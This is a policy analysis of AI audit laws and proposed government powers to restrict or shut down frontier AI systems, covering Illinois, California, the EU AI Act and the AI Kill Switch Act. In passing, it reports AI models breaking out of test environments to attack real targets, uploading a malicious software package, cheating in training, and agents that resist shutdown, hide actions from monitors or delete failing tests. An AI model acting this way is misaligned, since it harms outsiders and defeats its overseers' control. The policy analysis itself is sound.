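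The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It does not cover firms that only build software on somebody else's model. From 1 January 2028, each covered company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must address ten subjects, including the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, its security, its response to incidents and its internal use of models. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

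The audit duty starts on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Every year the company must hire a third party to check whether it has substantially complied with these rules. The auditor must be competent and employ or contract with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. A later section covers whether these rules make an auditor independent enough.

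The company must give auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act, but it may make them work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The auditors' report has to describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It also has to explain the method, list any conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The Act does not name an assurance level. Its emphasis on internal controls resembles AAL-2, but an auditor who decided that documents and interviews were enough could do a much less thorough audit.

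Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain them as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom-of-information requests. Its drafters therefore seem to have expected officials to hold some unredacted reports.

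A company that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a false statement about following it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company at the revenue threshold, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it would be trivial. The audit matters mainly as evidence, because without it the Attorney General would have little way of learning that a company had ignored its framework.

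From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and a damning audit has no effect on it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The Daily Herald reports that amendments to the bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the emergency management agency. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, what the audit covers and how company secrets are protected. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and barred private citizens from suing under the Act. Like the laws in California and New York, the Act deals only with catastrophic risk, so an auditor who followed it strictly would have no reason to examine the hospital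 agent's missing allergy warnings.

### California and Virginia: auditors before audits

California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 creates a category called independent verification organisations (IVOs) for auditors that can show the state they have expertise in assessing AI risks.

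SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its freedom from control by the companies it assesses. It must also set out how it would suspend or end an IVO's status, for instance after misleading audit reports or lapses in cybersecurity. The law does not require any company to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

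That clause is what remains of a much larger incentive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects summaries of the bill's versions, shows that an early version had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The certifier could also have withdrawn the certificate, which would have ended the legal protection.

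The early version would have given companies a strong reason to seek an audit, but also to look for a lenient one, and would have made lawsuits harder for victims to win. The final law avoids both problems, but as a result it gives companies little reason to volunteer for an audit.

Supporters see the two laws as groundwork for future audit requirements. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that they are a first step in building the infrastructure. The state will have settled on criteria for auditors before it requires any company to hire one, which suits the Chamber of Commerce's point better than its opposition to AB 1405 might suggest.

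Virginia went less far. HB 797 as introduced would have let organisations apply to a state technology agency for a licence as an IVO, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), but the version that passed only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required the commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether such a scheme is feasible. The commission had to consider how far AI risks can be measured, what standards already exist and what the scheme would cost. It had to examine licensing only if it favoured the idea. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes IVOs, nevertheless welcomed Virginia as the first state to advance the framework through legislation.

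### The federal draft and the European code

In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper describes its audit scheme: the federal government would license and oversee IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to retain them. This would combine the duty in Illinois with the vetting of auditors in California. The company would still choose its auditor, though only from bodies that the government had approved. (A separate federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, goes beyond audits and would let the government block dangerous models.)

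A company could also comply with the Illinois Act by following federal rules that the state's emergency management agency has designated. The agency may designate only rules that are at least as strict as the Act and that require independent audits, so a federal law that relied on disclosure alone would not qualify.

The European Union relies on outside testing of models more than on audits of companies. Developers can sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own teams, test the models that pose the most serious risks. A company may skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the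 extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for a failed search for qualified evaluators is realistic while they are scarce, but it also means that the shortage relaxes the duty. The Code covers a wider range of dangers than the American state laws SB 53 and RAISE. Brundage and colleagues find that the Code fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, which the state laws cover only partly, and that it partly covers social harms, which the state laws leave out.

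### What happens after a bad report

The table sets the AAL-2 proposal beside the schemes now in force or due to start.

| Scheme | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | What becomes public | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-2, as Brundage and colleagues propose it | The company hires an accredited auditor on disclosed terms | Parts of the models' inner workings, logs, decision records, staff | A summary or redacted report | The company can fix the fault before publication |
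| Illinois SB 315 | The company | All materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | A summary and a redacted report | The Attorney General may sue for a penalty if the company broke the rules |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | No right of access | No report on the company | No set consequence |
| EU Code of Practice | The company, if it has signed | Enough of the model to run the tests | Summaries, where the public needs them to manage the risk | The company must weigh it, and the AI Office can act under the AI Act |

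In every row, the company chooses the auditor, and the auditor cannot make the company do anything. In Illinois, a report that a developer had ignored its own release rules could embarrass the developer and, after a lawsuit, lead to a fine, but the state's Act gives nobody the power to order the company to withdraw the model in the meantime. California can take away an IVO's status but gains no power over the models the IVO examines. Europe's is the only row in which the results go to an authority that can restrict a model. That power comes from the AI Act itself, and the Code only helps companies follow the Act.

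Some supporters of audits prefer private auditors to government ones. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments will in any case have great influence over AI through regulation, law enforcement and national security. If they also did the auditing, a single institution would control most of the oversight, and its mistakes or political aims would affect all of it. Private auditors spread the work among organizations with different incentives and weaknesses. They can also hire specialists and adapt to new models faster than most public agencies. The government would keep a smaller role, setting minimum standards, accrediting auditors and punishing negligent ones, much as it does in financial auditing.

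In Illinois the argument was more about moderation. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said at the signing that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards rather than banning them or taking a hands-off approach, the Daily Herald reported. His examples only partly support an audit without a stop order, since aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. But a law that requires a report is easier to pass than one that lets an official shut down a product, and the House would have been less likely to pass the second kind unanimously.

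Separating the power to audit a system from the power to stop it also has a practical benefit. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and companies to work together and fix many problems before the report comes out. Engineers will probably speak more freely to an auditor who can recommend a repair than to one who can shut down their product. The drawback is that a company that disagrees with a finding still makes the final decision, and everyone else must rely on customers, insurers, investors or a court to change its mind.

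## The case for an outside power to restrict or shut down AI systems

People who want a public authority to have the power to stop AI systems object to leaving the final decision with the company. They argue that if an auditor finds a model dangerous and the company is still allowed to run it, more people know about the danger but nobody has reduced it.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, applies this argument to a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. The plan would require the Commerce Department's evaluators to test the most capable models before release. They could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if they missed their deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the company could go ahead without penalty. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that evaluators who cannot withhold permission do not really control releases.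 The deadline would also make the check weakest when the evaluators were busiest. Khan accepts that publicity and liability could work well enough for most risks, but not for catastrophes, which no later payment can undo.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* would limit this power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that makes the other dangers worse. In Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists several advocacy groups among the bill's supporters. Brendan Steinhauser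 of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of those groups, complains that no law even guarantees that companies can shut down their own systems.

### Questions without the power to compel answers

An exchange between Anthropic and members of Congress in 2026 shows how little a request can achieve without legal force. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins from its cybersecurity tests, described earlier. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 colleagues sent Amodei a letter with 17 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked him to provide, by 24 August, the logs, a timeline, and the number of times in the past year that a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment.

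The members of Congress who sent OpenAI 23 questions could not force it to answer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, points out that members of the minority party cannot call hearings, compel witnesses or issue subpoenas. The same day, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath.

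Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. On 2 September Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because Anthropic had not released the logs, fully answered most of the questions, or addressed the one about internal models. Anthropic had said its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-ins, but Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. He set a new deadline of 15 September.

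In Anthropic's defense, it disclosed the break-ins itself and then took further steps that nobody could have forced it to take. In a later assessment, it published the full transcript of the incident that worried it most and disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. In July, Anthropic had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks they leaned towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Casar had asked whether anything besides the models' own stated reasoning supported the July account, and the new experiments addressed that question. Anthropic also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

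Outsiders eventually learned much of what Casar had asked about, but Anthropic chose which transcript to publish and when. A subpoena could have changed that even if no one had the power to switch off a model. The episode is better evidence for a right to compel information than for a right to stop systems, although without access to the logs, an authority would have trouble deciding whether to stop a system.

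### Why an operator might stop too late

Supporters also doubt that a company will stop in time even when it knows about a danger. In a hypothetical case, an operator finds a fault in a system that customers are using. Suspending the system would cost the operator $50 million. Continuing to run it carries a 1% chance of a failure that would cost the operator $500 million and other people $20 billion.

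The operator's expected loss from continuing is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million. That is much less than $50 million, so the operator continues. Society's expected loss is 1% of $20.5 billion, or $205 million, which is more than $50 million, so the operator should stop.

Stopping the system would save the operator money only if the chance of failure were above 10%, but it would benefit society once the chance exceeded about 0.24%. Between those two thresholds, even a company that interprets its own test results honestly will keep the system running when stopping it would be better for everyone else.

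Competition widens the gap. Suppose customers would leave for a competitor during the suspension and not come back, raising the operator's cost to $300 million. The operator would then keep the system running until the chance of failure reached 60%. But most of the extra $250 million is not a loss to society, because the competitor gains it. If an authority could suspend every system with the same fault, no operator would lose customers to another by being careful. Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning. In August it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry, partly to guard against a race to the bottom.

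Companies sometimes stop without being ordered to. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and that Anthropic paused some for several weeks. Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month that spring and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These steps must have been expensive, and they count against the view that competition always keeps companies from stopping. But the summer pauses followed the break-ins, and they affected training and testing. It is harder to decide to withdraw a product that customers are paying for, as in the example.

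### How far liability closes the gap

If courts made the operator pay for all the damage, its expected loss from continuing would rise from $5 million to $205 million, and it would suspend the system without being ordered to.

But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If the operator is worth $3 billion, its expected loss is only $30 million, so it continues. The threat of lawsuits would make stopping worthwhile only if the operator had more than $5 billion to lose. The largest developers could pay $20 billion, but their victims would still have to win in court. If the victims had a one-in-five chance of winning, the expected loss would be $45 million, and even a very rich company would continue. Compulsory insurance would help cover losses that a company could not pay, if an insurer would cover such a sum, but it would not help victims prove what caused their losses.

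The legal rules matter as much as the sums of money at stake. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan rejects blanket immunity for developers but does not settle what standard of care they must meet, who may sue, or whether following the rules would be a defence. Until lawmakers decide these questions, a company cannot work out what it stands to lose.

The example's weak point is its assumed 1% chance of failure. If the true chance were 0.1%, society's expected loss would be $20.5 million, and the suspension would cost more than it saved. Nobody can yet reliably measure such a probability for an advanced AI system. An outside authority would not lose $50 million by stopping the system, but giving it the decision does not make the estimate more accurate.

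### What stopping a system involves

The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) would require companies to be able to stop inference (running the model to produce answers). They would also have to be able to cut off users' access, or to suspend a single account or pattern of use. Suspending one account is enough when the danger comes from one customer, but the operator has to act more widely when it comes from the model.

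Disabling one capability, such as the hospital agent's drafting of medication orders, may be enough. This is easy when the capability depends on a connection to another system. Knowledge that the model learned in training is harder to remove, and the usual remedy is a filter, which people may find ways around.

The operator could also go back to an older model. Anthropic did something similar during training in February 2026, when it discarded three days of work on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of cheating. But older models are not always safer. When Anthropic recreated one of the break-ins as a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to about 30% of the time. A regulator who ordered a return from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5 would have made that problem worse.

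A stop order should also forbid the operator from deleting the model's weights and logs. Anthropic revised its account of the break-ins partly by restarting the models from points in the recorded transcripts and changing the evidence they saw, which required both the weights and the logs. Lieu and Moran's bill would require companies to preserve forensic records for similar reasons.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. In the worst of the break-ins, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Shutting down the model at that point would not have removed the package. A shutdown order also has to come in time to prevent harm, and Anthropic did not notice the April break-in for about three months.

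### Released weights

All these measures depend on the model running on machines the operator controls. If customers use the model over the internet, the operator can cut them off within minutes, because they have no copy of it.

Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, alter it or pass it on. An authority could order the developer to stop offering downloads, and order websites and cloud companies within its jurisdiction to remove the model. That would make the model harder to find and to run at scale, but it would not remove private copies or copies abroad. The developer would not know how people were using those copies, which is why Khan says that a duty to report incidents does not fit open models. Stealing the weights of a hosted model creates the same problem.

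For released weights, then, the only reliable time to intervene is before publication. A model bill drafted in 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told officials to weigh the risk that an open model could not be withdrawn against the benefits of open, collaborative development. thezvi, in *RTFB*, thought this compromise unworkable because the bill also required plans to monitor a dangerous system and shut it down if necessary, which no developer can promise for weights it has given away. On that reasoning, a model dangerous enough to need a shutdown plan should never have open weights. Defenders of open models can reply that this sacrifices the benefits of openness to prevent a danger that may not exist, and that users with their own copies are safe from a mistaken shutdown.

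### Hospitals and utilities that depend on the system

A sudden stop can cause harm. A hospital that has used an agent for two years may have fewer staff who can write and check orders quickly by hand, so the first night without the agent could produce more errors than the fault that prompted the stop would have. An electricity company could manage for a few days without a model that plans repairs, but if the model also helped balance supply and demand from minute to minute, the company would need another system ready to take over.

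In the invented example, suspension was worth $205 million to society and cost the operator $50 million. If it also cost customers more than $155 million, keeping the system running would be better, at least until they had a substitute. Regulators could give essential users notice or temporarily leave them a restricted version. They could also require hospitals and utilities to practise working without the system before an emergency.

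Casar and his colleagues warned the Speaker that unstable AI could quickly endanger institutions "from hospitals to banks". As those institutions come to depend more on a system, its failure could do more damage, but switching it off also becomes harder.

### Who might hold the power

A regulator can employ specialists, compare companies and act quickly. Lieu and Moran would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A cabinet member can act quickly but is a political appointee whom the president can dismiss at any time.

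A court is better protected from politics than an agency and hears both sides, but it is slower and has less technical knowledge. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) offers lawmakers an option that combines the two. An agency would normally have to sue for an order against a company. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could immediately impose a temporary measure, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

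An auditor may know the system better than a government agency does, but a private firm that could shut down its client would be under great pressure from that client. Anthropic therefore gives the auditor a smaller role. If an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency would have grounds to act but would decide whether to do so.

The company that rents computers to an AI developer could stop a model running on them even if the developer refused or had lost control of it. But the company generally sees less of what the model is doing than the developer does, and it may own shares in the developer or sell a competing model. It therefore seems better suited to carrying out a shutdown order than to deciding whether to issue one.

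An international body could, in principle, remove a country's fear that stopping its own companies would only help foreign ones. Countries would first have to admit the body's inspectors and enforce its orders at home. The European Union comes closest to having such a body, since its AI Office covers all member states, but the Office's authority is limited to the European market.

### Aircraft, reactors and drugs

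Amodei compares advanced AI to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. The comparison with aircraft is useful because an aviation authority can ground every aircraft of one type when a fault in one may be present in all. Copies of an AI model also share the same weights and tend to share faults. But crash investigators can often find the part that failed, and the authority can let the fleet fly again once airlines have replaced it. Anthropic looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single cause, so a regulator might struggle to say what would have to change before such a model could return.

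A nuclear regulator can order a plant to close, but closing it takes more than turning a switch, because the operators must keep cooling the fuel. Unlike an AI system, a reactor has instruments that show when it is leaving its safe range, and it can't be copied overnight. Amodei thinks the most powerful AI may eventually resemble nuclear material that people could turn into weapons, and that it might then need stricter controls than aircraft do.

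Withdrawing released weights is most like a drug recall, because the product is already in other people's hands. But pharmacies can send back their stock, and any bottles they miss will run out or expire, unlike copies of a model.

### Error, abuse and lost benefits

Regulators will often be wrong. In the invented example, an authority that suspended 100 systems, each with a 1% chance of failure, would on average prevent one disaster, and the other 99 suspensions would look like mistakes. The policy would still be worthwhile, costing $5 billion and preventing $20.5 billion of damage, but few officials could defend that record for long. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make such choices well. The US government has already lifted restrictions on two Anthropic models less than three weeks after imposing them, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn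 on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile.

Supporters reply that most orders need not be shutdowns. An authority could begin by slowing a system or restricting one use, and it would have to reconsider a temporary order when the time limit ran out. In the example, a restriction that cost $5 million and removed nine-tenths of the risk would leave an expected loss of $20.5 million, for a total of $25.5 million, about half the cost of a full suspension. If the restriction removed only half the risk, the full suspension would be the better choice. Anthropic favors limiting models already in use only in extreme cases.

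A more serious worry is that an official could abuse the same power to punish a company for its politics. The 2024 model bill would have let a president declare an AI emergency for up to a year without Congress, suspend permits and seize model weights. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the bill "abjectly unconstitutional". thezvi supported many of its aims but feared that officials could use its vague permit rules to favour insiders or shut out people they disliked. The fear is plausible, since Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes an administration using increasingly drastic powers on the industry, "and Anthropic in particular".

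Anthropic's answer is to limit what can trigger an order. The agency would have to show that the company had failed to publish a required report, that the evaluator was unqualified, too close to the company or short of time or access, or that an assessment had found a significant danger. It could not act on its own view of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and a company could challenge an order through a fast court review. These limits could also keep the agency from acting on a real danger. Anthropic says that its own pre-release tests did not show misalignment as severe as the break-ins did. If independent evaluators had missed it too, the agency would have had no grounds to act, even if its staff were worried.

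thezvi defends emergency powers on different grounds. A president who believed that an AI system was about to cause a disaster would try to stop it whatever the statute said, so it is better to have a law that says how. This is persuasive about real emergencies, but says little about what officials should be able to do the rest of the time.

People would lose the benefits of a useful system while it was off, and companies might not make some investments if an official could halt their product. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network replies that cars can go fast because they have brakes, and that customers will trust AI with more important work if somebody can stop it. That is plausible for a hospital, but it is a prediction by a supporter of the bill. Some people also suspect that strict rules favor the companies already in the lead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous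 AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, which should spare most start-ups until they approach the frontier.

Appeals protect companies from error and abuse, but they take time. thezvi complains that the 2024 bill gave companies several chances to overturn a refusal, as if the main danger were punishing an innocent developer rather than releasing a dangerous model. The delay is less dangerous if the system is restricted during the appeal. Under Anthropic's provision for imminent danger, the restriction would apply first and lapse if the court did not uphold it. If the company could instead keep the system running until the last appeal, it would have little reason to settle early, and the fault in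 the invented example might cause its $20 billion of damage before the judges ruled.

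## Laws and bills that let governments restrict or stop AI systems

The European Union already has a law that lets officials take an AI model off the market, while the United States has only proposals. By early December 2026, at least six federal bills and drafts proposed letting the government block, restrict or shut down advanced models, and California legislators introduced more bills on 7 December. Though described similarly in press releases, the proposals would differ in effect depending on who may give an order, what has to happen first, what the order can require, how a company can challenge it, and the penalty for refusing.

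### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU AI Act puts the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, in charge of general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documents and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is following the rules. If that information isn't enough, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer must then give access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the Illinois audit law.

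Under Article 93, the Commission may tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion.

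The conditions for using these powers are oddly uneven. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A restriction or recall is more drastic, yet Article 93 requires only that it meet the general test of being "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, but the wording gives officials considerable discretion.

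The Act also allows negotiation. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a company before asking it for anything, and if the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. A company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, lower or raise a fine. A challenge does not by itself suspend the decision.

The Commission has held these powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission does not yet have much to enforce for some older models. Article 93's measures for restricting, withdrawing and recalling models are designed for models that a company supplies to other people. It remains unsettled how far the Act covers a model that only the developer's own staff use.

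### Finished systems in the European Union

National authorities supervise most finished AI systems, such as a hospital's agent. If one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the AI Office has the same powers over that system as a national authority would.

Suppose a hospital buys a system that decides which emergency patients staff see first, which the EU AI Act lists as a high-risk use. If the national authority has good reason to think the system endangers patients, Article 79 requires it to investigate. If it finds a breach of the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't act, the authority must restrict or ban the system in that country and inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the other member states must take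 suitable measures too. Under Article 82, the authority can also order a company to remove the danger from a high-risk system that complies with the Act.

The hospital agent from the earlier examples, which drafts medication orders, would probably count as a medical device. The EU's law on medical devices has its own procedures for corrections and recalls, which would replace those in Article 79 if they protect patients equally well. Under either set of procedures, an authority could act over missing allergy warnings well before the harm became catastrophic, which none of the American texts below would allow.

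In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest for the uses on the Act's list, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Under that timetable, an authority could order the recall of a high-risk system for breaking the Act before most of the rules for such systems had taken effect.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

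Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced on 23 July 2026, is the closest American counterpart to a pure power to stop AI systems. According to the bill text from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, valued at market prices for cloud computing. It applies to companies that operate such a system or a product that incorporates one, offer the system to others through a hosted service, programming interface or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

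A software firm that rented a model and earned $500 million from agents built on it would seem to meet these conditions, though it isn't a frontier developer in the usual sense. The conditions also leave out some companies that many people would want to include. A developer that lets people download a model's weights, but doesn't run the model for them, could argue that a download is not comparable to a hosted service. A new company with a very capable model and few customers would not meet the revenue threshold. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to revisit the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, paying attention to how developers release their weights, so later rules could close some of these gaps.

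Each covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its system and would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures, including slowing the system down, disabling one capability, and moving customers to a backup or an older version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

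The power to give orders is narrower. The Secretary, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, may order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill counts four kinds of event:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
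- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

Only the second requires anyone to have been hurt, so the bill allows earlier action than a rule that an incident "has occurred" might suggest. The Secretary could act after an agent deceived its monitor, even if nobody had been harmed.

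The last two kinds of event may be too easy to find. Suppose a coding agent is told to make a program pass its tests, deletes the failing tests, and omits this from its report to an automatic monitor. Its developer did not intend that goal, and the agent concealed an action, so the bill, read literally, covers the incident, although the sensible response is to fix the agent. The bill guards against overreaction mainly by requiring that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

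But if a company's own tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody had yet tried, the Secretary could not order anything. The hospital agent's fault also would not qualify until ten patients had died or the damage had reached $100 million, because an agent that drops a warning by mistake is not pursuing a goal of its own. The bill asks the Secretary to consider rules under which companies prepare for a "credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary cannot issue an order until an incident happens.

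If the Secretary orders a shutdown, the company must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn affected users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance, by inspecting the site if necessary, and reports to Congress. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while the request is pending. The Secretary has five days to answer, after which the request counts as refused. The company may also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

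Silence usually helps the party that wants no change, which here is the government. This suits a real emergency, when officials may have no time to write a careful reply, but a company with a good case might get no reasons for the refusal and have to go to court to learn them. The report to Congress offers a little protection because it must explain why the Secretary concluded that an incident had occurred.

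A company that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The limit for other violations is $2 million a day. In the previous section's invented example, where a suspension would cost the operator $50 million, three days of defiance at the higher rate would cost more than obeying. A large developer that expected to lose billions during a shutdown might tolerate the daily penalty for some time, but the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

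### A failure during internal testing

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definition of a covered incident. This is sensible because testers deliberately provoke models into deceiving monitors and resisting shutdown, and companies would have a reason to test less if they had to report every success.

A test can still harm outsiders. In the worst of the Anthropic break-ins described earlier, 15 real systems installed a malicious package from a model under test. The bill's exclusion covers red-teaming, which it defines as structured testing in a controlled environment, and "other structured testing", which it leaves undefined. The government could argue that a test accidentally connected to the internet was not controlled, but a cybersecurity test whose isolation has failed still looks like a structured test. The company would therefore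 have a good argument that the Secretary could not act, even if the escaped model had killed ten people, because the exclusion applies to all four kinds of event.

A narrower exclusion could cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Testers could then keep provoking models, and an escape from it would count as an incident.

Because the bill requires that a company offer its system to others, it is unclear whether it covers models a company uses only internally. Anthropic's staff, for example, already use Model 2, which the company does not plan to release. No customer buys Model 2, so it brings in no outside users or revenue on its own. On one reading of the bill, Anthropic is therefore not a covered company with respect to Model 2. On another, Anthropic qualifies through the models it sells, and its shutdown duties extend to any sufficiently expensive system it has, because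 the bill refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity". The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, but a company facing penalties of $20 million a day would argue for the first.

Even on the second reading, the Secretary's power would depend on what the staff were doing at the time. If Model 2 switched off a monitor while writing ordinary code, that would be a covered incident, but the same act during a safety test would not be.

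### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

The other main federal bills are the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a permanent system for evaluating advanced models, overseen by a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

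The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill about transparency and audits. Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the original cosponsors. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it supplied the legislative text for one part of their earlier Great American AI Act draft. In a summary covered in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors promised uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. They listed independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers.

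Trahan's revised version gives up that uniformity by leaving stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs) to examine models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte in early December, but Obernolte had not signed on to the new version. A regulator that can block a dangerous model without first defining what counts as safe gains flexibility, but companies would find its decisions harder to predict and easier to challenge in court as arbitrary.

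Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with IVOs examining the model. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore hold up a release, whereas under most of the other proposals a model can go on sale unless an official steps in. Under the OpenAI plan that Khan criticised, a missed deadline also let the company go ahead. Licensing delays would burden the company and its customers, even when the model turns out to be harmless.

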